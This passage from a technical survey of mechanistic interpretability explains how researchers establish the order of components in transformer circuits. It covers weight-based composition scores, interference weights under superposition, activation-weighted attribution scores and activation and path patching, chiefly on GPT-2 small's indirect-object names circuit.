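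The search also relied on patching to identify 7.9 as an inhibition head, and on experiments on the names task to show which of the head's 64 components mattered. The result is evidence that researchers can use weights to extend a circuit from a known member. Finding the circuit without a starting point would be harder, because GPT-2 small has 9,216 OV components and most of them have nothing to do with this task.

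Two links between whole heads do not establish a path, but chains of links are more informative when they go through a component, because it has only one input direction and one output direction. If 3.0 writes to the input of 7.9.6 and 9.9 reads from the output of 7.9.6, then whatever 7.9.6 picks up from 3.0 can reach 9.9. Whether it does on a given text still depends on the attention patterns and on what 3.0 writes.

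The same method found links that nobody had reported. Merullo and colleagues searched every earlier head for components that match the queries of head 9.9, and found strong matches in 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. Component 8.3.0 was the strongest match, ahead of every inhibition head, but deleting it lowered the inhibition score on names prompts by less than 0.01. Forcing it to take large values on the same prompts did change the score. The connection works, but the model barely uses it on the names task, which makes 8.3 a real counterpart of the link from A to C.

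Head 8.3 seems to do something else. On ordinary text it often attends to a word that could plausibly come next. Merullo and colleagues built 84 pairs of sentences like "I saw the book. I am reading the", with a verb that either suits the noun or doesn't. The head gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and about 5% to those that didn't. It does not copy words, since it scored 0% on a copying test on which head 9.9 scored 100%. It may signal to head 9.9 which words are relevant, but the evidence for that is weak. Adding a large multiple of the output direction of 8.3.0 raised head 9.9's attention to the relevant word from 9% to 12% on average, with inconsistent results across examples. Such tests are needed to distinguish a link that serves another behaviour from an interference weight, which has no function.

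### Channels too broad for one component

Merullo and colleagues found no outlier component for key composition between heads 4.11 and 5.5. A search for single strong components would therefore miss one of the best-established connections in the circuit. The connection does show up in the whole-matrix score, as in Wang's map.

The two results are compatible because the squared whole-matrix score is an average over components, so it can be high when many components each match a little better than chance. The connection from 4.11 probably has to be broad, because an induction head must receive the identity of the previous token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The inhibition heads mostly signal which of two positions to avoid, and one direction is enough for that. Both scores are therefore needed, since the absence of an outlier component is evidence only against a narrow channel.

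Scoring a group of components together could be a compromise between scoring whole matrices and scoring single components. The subspace score in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* uses the r strongest directions of each head, so it would miss a channel outside the top r. For example, it would miss component 7.9.6, the seventh strongest in its head, if r were less than seven.

### Do components match what the model uses?

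Singular value decomposition always returns components at right angles, whether or not the model's features are. If two singular values are equal, their components are also arbitrary, because any rotation of the pair within its plane gives an equally valid decomposition. For a channel that spans two components, like the one from 3.0, it is safer to report the plane than the two directions.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine when components should correspond to features. In their simple model, each token is a sum of feature vectors, and a head learns to attend whenever feature x is present in the query token and feature y in the key token. They prove that the trained QK matrix then has a single component, with directions proportional to Σ_X^-1 x and Σ_Y^-1 y, where Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how all the features are spread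 over the space. If the features are spread evenly, the directions are exactly x and y. In a simulation with 100 features in 50 dimensions, a head that had to respond to 20 pairs with different strengths learned one component for each pair. The features in those pairs also became orthogonal to the rest.

Real models have no list of known features to check against, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. If components match features, a few components should account for most of the attention score between two given tokens, and they did in GPT-2 and Pythia. However, the theorem covers QK matrices but not OV matrices, and most of the evidence in *Talking Heads* comes from splitting the OV matrices of the writing heads.

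In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used a task to select the components. They gave every component of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. They replaced the activations of low-weight components with activations from an altered prompt. With about 9% of components kept, accuracy on the names task was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. The selected components reproduced the model's predictions much better than the largest components or random ones.

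In the name mover head 9.6, the strongest component responds mainly to the first token of a text, whatever the task. The seventh separates names from action words such as "went" and "gave", and the 28th responds to names. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* treats a head's top components as a description of its behaviour, which may hold on average but is a poor guide to a particular circuit. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their method can't find a function that lies between several directions, because it keeps the directions fixed, and that preserving the output doesn't establish what each component causes.

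### Adding the input

Tracing methods use the components together with the activations from a run, which supply the information missing from the two-dimensional example. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) starts from a head and a pair of tokens it attends between. It isolates the part of each earlier head's output that affects this attention, keeps the few heads with large contributions, and repeats the process from each of them. In the example, this would correctly trace head B back to A but find no contribution from A to head C, since A wrote nothing along the first direction.

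On 256 names prompts in GPT-2 small, the most frequent links in the trace gave a set of heads that included about two thirds of the heads in the 2022 circuit of Wang and colleagues (recall 0.69). About half of the heads in the set were in that circuit (precision 0.52). Some of the others may be errors, and some may appear because the trace explains why heads attend where they do, while the circuit contains heads that matter for the answer.

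*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defines the tracing step precisely. When a head attends from one token to another, the method looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the attention would not have occurred if those components had not written to that subspace. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) improves the method and extracts a circuit for an individual prompt from one forward pass, without patching. Tracing therefore takes little compute, but the counterfactual is calculated from one recorded run. Confirming it still requires removing the signal and rerunning the model.

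### Beyond GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Pythia-160m. Path patching pointed to one inhibition head, 6.6, that feeds mover head 9.5. Again, a single component, 6.6.2, accounted for most of the inhibition. An induction head in layer 4 had a high V-composition score with that component. Adding the component to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. They regarded Q- and K-composition scores as unavailable for models with rotary encoding, so the weights could provide evidence only for the V-composition link in this model.

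Wang looked for narrow channels in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters by pooling all heads instead of taking them in pairs. Wang first found the ten directions of the stream that the heads, the embeddings and the output matrix use most, then picked the two that carry the most position information relative to token information. For the Pythia models, the position information had to be estimated from activations. In all six models tested, deleting the two directions at every layer removed 82 to 96% of the gain from seeing a block of random tokens a second time, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

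The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text of any kind. For them, the experiment shows that the two directions are essential, but it is weak evidence of a channel specific to induction. Pooling also discards the identity of the writers and readers, so these directions can't be used to order the heads.

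## Separating weights that are used from weights that are merely large

Singular components divide a head into at most 64 orthogonal directions. But language models appear to represent far more concepts than their residual streams have dimensions, using overlapping directions, and MLPs do much of the computation. Many researchers therefore build circuits from learned features instead of heads. They often use transcoders, which are wide networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder has thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any given token.

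Each feature reads the residual stream along one vector, its encoder, and writes along another, its decoder. The virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is the inner product of the earlier decoder and the later encoder. When the earlier feature is active, it adds its activation times the virtual weight to the later feature's input at the same position, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear function, matrix products can also describe links into and out of MLPs.

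Unlike composition scores, virtual weights do not change when the residual stream is stretched, but they do depend on the scale of the features. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder leaves what it writes unchanged but halves every virtual weight from that feature. Raw weights from different features are therefore comparable only once the features' scales are fixed.

### Why unused connections can be large

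The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but a transcoder for it may have tens of thousands of features. The features then have to share dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three features in a plane can point at most 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two of their unit vectors is −0.5. If the model reads and writes each feature along its own direction, each feature receives its own signal at weight 1 and the other two signals at −0.5.

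The same argument works for any number of features. Suppose n features have unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d. The matrix of their inner products has trace n and at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least n²/d. The n diagonal entries are all 1, so the average squared overlap between two different features is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this bound is about 0.04, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 0.2.

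Such overlaps do little harm if the features rarely occur together. Training also cannot adjust one virtual weight in isolation, because each is a product of vectors that many others share. A large weight between two features that never occur together can therefore persist because no training pressure reduces it.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note with preliminary results, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and output them unchanged. The correct circuit connects each feature only to itself, so any virtual weight between two different features is a side effect of the compression. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the weights connecting each feature to itself were again clearly positive, but the side-effect weights were unrelated to those in the first copy.

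In that network, real weights were mostly larger than the rest, so a threshold on size would have removed most of the noise. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that each depend on a few particular inputs. Here the real weights and the side effects overlapped in size, as they appear to do in language models, so no threshold can separate them.

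Researchers call these side effects interference weights, and Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the model had room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss. A useful weight that compression has shrunk would contain interference under the first definition but would be real under the second. The work described next uses the loss-based definition, so an interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

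### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a real but very small transformer that they trained on English text and code. It has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices to get the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits.

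| Link | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Token or position to logit, through an OV matrix | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through an OV matrix | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, through a QK matrix | 104.9 |

This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The experimenters can delete any single virtual weight, but no edit to the original parameters corresponds to that deletion.

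### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output distribution, whether for better or worse. Let p be the probabilities that the model gives to each token, and let a be the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits. Then

fisher(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[a^T F a], with F = diag(p) − pp^T.

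The average E runs over tokens of text, and F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. Removing the weight changes the logits from z to z − a, so the divergence is exactly log Z(z − a) − log Z(z) + p·a, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. When this is expanded to second order in a, the first-order terms cancel, leaving half the variance of a under p. The variance is zero if the weight raises all logits equally, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

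For a weight w that feeds a single logit j, the formula reduces to ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)], where s is the activation of the source. With equal source activations, a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of one half is therefore about 150 times as effective as a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Weights into a feature need an extra step because the feature is active only above a threshold. Turner and colleagues compute the feature's activation with and without each weight, then pass the difference on to the logits. This also lets them detect weights that keep a feature switched off.

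Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative values. For weights into a logit, the change on one token is

Δℓ = log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1[j = t],

where t is the correct next token and the last factor is 1 if j is that token and 0 otherwise. Estimating the average takes a lot of text because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness only for some weights, using a billion tokens for random samples and the entire training set for the worked examples.

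### Large weights that mislead, and large weights that don't

In one example, the model correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the last term of the helpfulness formula is always zero. The weight is positive, so the logarithm is always negative, and removing the weight would lower the loss every time "IN" occurs.

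The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage in practice because other paths push "utions" down. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other sensible capitalised endings. The raw weights could hardly have produced this ranking, since their median size is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

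For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful. The positive ones raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and the strongest negative ones suppress tokens such as "European". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size changes little, so large weights are not suspect in general.

Ranking weights by effectiveness works less cleanly for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages. The feature's largest weights, which point to tokens in Arabic script, are ineffective or harmful. The ranking moves them down the list, but some harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

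A feature that fires on newlines in blocks of code is the most instructive case for questions of order. Position reaches this feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 texts, a regression of one contribution on the other had a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912. The largest sum of the two is only about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. Its largest positive inputs come from position embeddings, so those weights alone would suggest that it detects position in the text.

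The input that activates the feature comes through attention from tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input. The feature tells them apart because other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights into it, while the newline token has a weak positive one. Looking only for the strongest positive inputs would have missed both the attention path and the inhibition. Both position links are active on every token, so checking only whether they are active would not have exposed the mistake either.

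Effectiveness is averaged over all tokens, so a weight that matters greatly on one token in a million gets a low score. Someone studying a rare behaviour, such as choosing between two names, should therefore average it over prompts that show the behaviour rather than over general text.

### Removing weights does not leave a small circuit

Turner and colleagues next deleted weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. These increases are small compared with the gap between the full model's loss of 3.38 and the 8.32 for guessing uniformly, so most virtual weights contribute almost nothing. Deleting weights by size raised the loss much more at every level of pruning.

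A sample of 1,111 weights shows why this works. The least effective weights barely affected the loss in either direction. Those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Pruning 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. With only 1% left, roughly the size of the original, the pruned model performs badly. In a separate sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. The share is still tens of percent when counting only weights whose confidence interval excludes zero.

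However, an estimated 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. A reader who wants the main links could perhaps work with the 2.4%, but that is still about eight million weights. These shares come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have a different effect. Turner and colleagues think that choosing better units, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, is more promising than finding a better score.

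### Cheaper scores that use activations

Computing effectiveness for every link in a large model is impractical. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use simpler scores that multiply a virtual weight by a statistic of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Let a_i be the activation of the source, a_j that of the target, and V_ij the virtual weight. Expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted variant (TWERA) are

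ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] V_ij

TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) V_ij.

ERA and TWERA are both zero if the source and target features are never active together, but they treat rare targets differently. Suppose the target is active on 1% of tokens, and the source has an activation of 2 on each of them. ERA is then 0.02 times the virtual weight, while TWERA is 2 times the virtual weight, because it averages only over tokens where the target is active and gives more weight to those where it is strongly active.

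Ameisen and colleagues tested the scores on an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features therefore sums the decoders for the layers in between. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to unrelated features. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible links, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

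In the same model, they counted how often pairs of features were active together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never were. Some of these links may operate on text outside the sample, so the count is suggestive evidence of interference but not proof. (Turner and colleagues attribute this count to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, but it comes from the 18-layer model.)

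TWERA can be high for a tiny virtual weight if the two features often occur together, so it may mostly reflect correlation. Inhibition is a more serious problem for both scores. If a negative weight always keeps its target off, the two features are never active together and both scores are zero, so a graph built from either one could leave out the link.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had more success with raw virtual weights when they kept only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining links made sense. Features for a single number fed features for combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these fed features for sums ending in 5. They also found that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. But they found the model's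 global connections mostly hard to understand.

An argument and an experiment support the order of steps in the addition circuit without relying on the size of any weight. With attention patterns held fixed, a feature's input is a sum of one term for each number. Its input for 1+4 plus its input for 2+3 therefore equals its input for 1+3 plus its input for 2+4. A feature that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, which the combination features provide. Interventions also supported this order. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36+59, the combination features and the features for the last digit of the sum weakened too, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

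At least in toy models, scores based on joint activity are far from the best available. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy network of Olah and colleagues, though they had to freeze the weights that compress the features to make it work reliably. They compared four scores (raw weights, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of joint activity) with methods that use the loss directly. One such method averages gradients over partly ablated versions of the network. Another, their own, leaves the network unchanged and learns to rank its weights so that the network works as well as possible with only the top k, for randomly varying k. Both methods recovered the weights of the known circuit much better than the four scores did.

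This result seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' view that a sharper score would gain little. The models may explain the difference. The toy network imitates a circuit that is sparse by construction, so there is sparse structure for a good score to reveal, but nobody knows whether the transformer's computation is sparse in terms of tokens and features.

### Consequences for order

A weight hierarchy that draws an arrow for every large virtual weight would place "IN" upstream of "utions". That link adds to the logit whenever "IN" occurs, but it has almost no effect on the output. Links between features that are never active together do not operate, and the weights alone do not show which links are used. A correct graph therefore requires data on which features are active together, and preferably also on how each link affects the output.

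Errors also accumulate along chains. If 80% of the links in a graph are real and the errors are independent, all three links in a three-link chain are real only about half the time. A chain of real links can also fail because the links operate on different texts. If feature A activates B only in code, and B activates C only in poetry, both links have a positive ERA, but A never influences C through B. Pairwise statistics cannot rule this out, so a claim about a chain needs evidence that all its features are active on the same inputs, and a test of whether the first feature affects the last.

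The one-layer model could not show any of this because its architecture fixes the order completely. Attention comes before the MLP and the MLP before the output, no head reads from another head, and no feature feeds another feature. The "IN" example shows that training can leave a large, harmful virtual weight in a transformer, and this finding doesn't rely on the transcoder, since both ends of the link are tokens. The example does not show whether later layers in a deeper model would amplify interference, cancel it or come to depend on it.

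Virtual weights between features in deeper models also leave out much of what attention does. The global weights of Ameisen and colleagues include only direct paths through the residual stream. Their graphs for individual prompts add the content that heads move, but hold attention patterns fixed. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", such a graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It does not show why the model attended there, so it misses the main dependency in the induction circuit, the link from the previous-token head to the induction head.

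Predictions about chains of features were also less reliable than predictions about neighbouring features. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the 18-layer model, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the changes their replacement model predicted, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They note that when attention is frozen, an experiment on two directly linked features is almost certain to confirm the link because it largely repeats the matrix product, so the real test is whether the features after those two change as predicted.

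The number of steps in such a graph also depends on the transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. The average path length from input to output was 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the model may repeat the step in several layers, so neither number measures its causal depth.

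## Establishing causal order by patching

Researchers usually establish causal order by activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The first uses a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that differs in some key respect. The third repeats one of these runs, but the experimenter overwrites a chosen activation with its value from the other. The result depends on the prompts, the metric, the direction of copying, and whether the change can reach the whole model or only one later component.

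### Choosing the prompts

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other about which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them locates components that distinguish the two leaders. It misses components that identify the answer as a country, because those behave the same way on both prompts.

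The names task shows how much this choice matters. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on clean prompts but replaced the outputs of the four inhibition heads with their outputs on altered prompts. In the table, "John and Mary … John" stands for the clean prompt.

| Prompt supplying the inhibition heads' outputs | What differs from the clean prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … John" | nothing | 3.55 |
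| "Bob and Alice … Bob" | both names | 2.45 |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | which name is repeated | 1.77 |
| "Mary and John … John" | whether the repeated name comes first or second | −0.99 |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | which name is repeated, and its place | −3.16 |

Patching the inhibition heads from prompts with unrelated names lowers the logit difference by less than a third, because those prompts keep the repeated name in the same place and most of the heads' signal survives. That test alone would understate the heads' importance. Patching from prompts that move the repeated name reverses the model's preference. To search for every head involved, Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names, where no name is repeated and the task has no right answer.

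Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this to replacing the tokens with similar ones. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. On the names task, noise made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although the head normally helps. With noise, the head largely stopped attending to the first mention of the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text does not produce,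 and they recommend replacing tokens.

Ablation, a related method, sets an activation to zero or to its average over many texts, so it needs no second prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They switched to averages over prompts with three different names. These averages remove the information about repetition but still indicate that a name is present.

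### Choosing a metric

For the names task, researchers usually measure the difference between the two names' logits. Components that raise both logits equally don't affect this difference, and each component's contribution to it is roughly additive. Probabilities change less regularly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on its starting value. Researchers who measure probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads of the names circuit using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

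The logit difference can also make damage look like partial recovery. A corrupted prompt often makes the model favour the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference by lowering that answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

To support a claim about order, an experimenter should record the later component's activation as well as the output. For a name mover, a suitable measure is its attention to each name.

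A claim that one head affects a later one also needs a threshold, because all later components read from the same residual stream, and changing an early head alters nearly every later activation at least slightly. One solution is to report the change as a share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose a mover head gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one. If patching an earlier head lowers the 0.6 to 0.35, the patch accounts for half of the difference.

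### Choosing a direction

Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean values. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give different results when the output depends on more than one component. If the output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the output, but corrupting only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these AND and OR gates and adds a third type, the ADDER, where contributions sum. It proves that noising finds all the members of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds all the members of OR and ADDER gates. A search in only one direction can therefore miss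 part of a circuit.

Denoising can also make earlier components unnecessary, which matters for order, because a restored activation already reflects everything that came before it in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head's output is still corrupted. Restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing.

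Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit that carries all the necessary information. Noising would find the neuron, the head and both words, so it is the better default for identifying the steps in a chain.

### Why patching single components does not establish order

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to individual components and finally to the paths between them. On the names task, a coarse sweep shows that the information about the repeated name is at the second "John" in early layers and at the final "to" after layers 7 and 8, where the inhibition heads are. The sweep shows where the information moves, but not which heads depend on which.

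Patching heads one at a time does not answer that question either. Suppose an input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component A copies the input, and component B is in a later layer. In a chain, B copies A and the output is B. In a parallel pair, B copies the input directly and the output is A + B. The table also includes a parallel pair whose output is A × B, and a mixed circuit in which B copies A but A also reaches the output directly. Each entry is the size of the change in the output.

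| Intervention on the clean run | Chain: B = A, output = B | Parallel: output = A + B | Parallel: output = A × B | Mixed: B = A, output = A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupt B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupt A, hold B at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch only the path from A to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting A or B alone changes the output by 1 in both the chain and the parallel sum. Knowing that A is in an earlier layer does not help distinguish them, because that is true in every column.

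Corrupting both components distinguishes the chain from the parallel sum. In the chain, corrupting A also corrupts B, so corrupting B directly makes no further difference. In the parallel sum, each component contributes separately, so the changes add up. However, the parallel product gives the same result as the chain, because corrupting either factor reduces the output to zero.

Holding B at its clean value measures the part of A's effect that bypasses B. The chain gives 0 because A has no other route to the output. But we can't conclude from a result of 1 that B is independent of A, because the mixed circuit also gives 1. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a similar case, in which B reads from A to amplify or cancel a signal that A also sends directly. They note that patching components one at a time can't distinguish this case from a simple chain.

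In this table, only patching the path from A to B separates the circuits where B depends on A from those where it does not. If we corrupt A, let only B receive the change, and find that both B's activation and the metric change, then A comes before B on the prompts and positions tested. To establish that A acts only through B, we must also show that corrupting A does not change the metric when B keeps its clean value.

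A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Later components may compensate for the change, or a third component may carry A's influence to B. If A feeds C and C feeds B, a strict path patch keeps C at its clean value and shows no direct link from A to B, even though A comes before B. Letting C respond to the change in A would reveal the dependence. An arrow from A to B is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether it includes influence through other components.

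### Tracing the names circuit back from the output

The path-patching procedure of Wang and colleagues tests the link from a sending head to a receiver, which can be the output or the queries, keys or values of later heads. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all activations.
2. Do the same on the prompt with three different names.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the second run, holding every other head at its clean output. MLPs and normalisation respond to the change. Record what the receiver would compute from its altered input.
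4. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond. Measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They began with the output as the receiver and tested each head at the final "to". Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching any of the three name movers lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching either negative head, 10.7 or 11.10, raised it.

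The movers gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. Each mover's OV matrix, applied directly to the representation of a name, put that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next patched paths into the movers' queries and found the four inhibition heads. These heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", so the next step was to look for heads that influence them at that position. Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads had the strongest effects, which came through the inhibition heads' values. Finally, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the induction heads' keys at "and" and found the two previous-token heads.

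To test what the duplicate-token and induction heads contribute, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that gave the wrong position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The inhibition heads' position signal therefore comes almost entirely from these earlier heads.

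Path patching also separated effects that patching whole heads would have combined. The duplicate-token heads help the model through the inhibition heads' values but hurt it through those heads' keys. The same experiment on the keys identified three more heads that help: 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

These results satisfy the path test for each pair of neighbouring steps but leave some gaps. Wang and colleagues did not test paths into the movers' keys or values. They reasoned that the values only copy names, and that the keys at "Mary" probably hold little information about the task because "Mary" comes early in the sentence. They also assembled the four-step chain from separate experiments, and in the last one the effect of the previous-token heads could take any route from the induction heads to the output. Testing the whole chain would require confining the change to each successive link. *Localizing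 Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general way of stating and testing such claims.

Checks on the circuit as a whole don't close these gaps. When every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some sets left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original value of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use when those heads are missing.

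### What later work has revised

Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the circuit by patching one head at a time at all positions, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted prompts by token replacement and measured the logit difference, they found three of the four inhibition heads and both negative heads, but only one of the three movers and one of the two induction heads. They detected no heads outside the original circuit. They concluded that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

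The position signal is also better understood now. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. They had shown that putting more text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56), which rules out absolute position but does not distinguish distance from a simpler signal about which of the two names came first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the simpler kind of signal, one that directs the movers away from either the first or the second name.

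*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same general sequence of duplicate detection, inhibition and copying in GPT-2 medium. But the head with the largest effect in path patching was 19.1, a negative head that seems to lower the score of the repeated name directly, so suppression in that model does not depend only on changing where the mover heads attend. The paper also argues that part of the circuit is a more general mechanism for copying from a list of options, which the model uses on other tasks.

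### Inferring stages from layers in larger models

Researchers now apply the same methods to larger models, where they can be tempted to infer a sequence of stages from the order of the layers. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, writing step-by-step deductions. They patched head outputs from clean runs into corrupted runs and plotted the average effect of the strongest heads in each layer. From these curves they inferred a "temporal computational structure" in which the models first match rule conditions, then apply a search strategy, then select a premise and a rule, and finally decide whether to add more premises.

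The curves come from patching single heads, so they can't show whether the components act in that sequence or in parallel. They also concern different output tokens, since a model selects a premise at one token and a rule at a later one. A head's layer number therefore does not show which decision came first. The heads also overlap in depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, one important head for matching rule conditions is in layer 19, while one for selecting rules is in layer 17.

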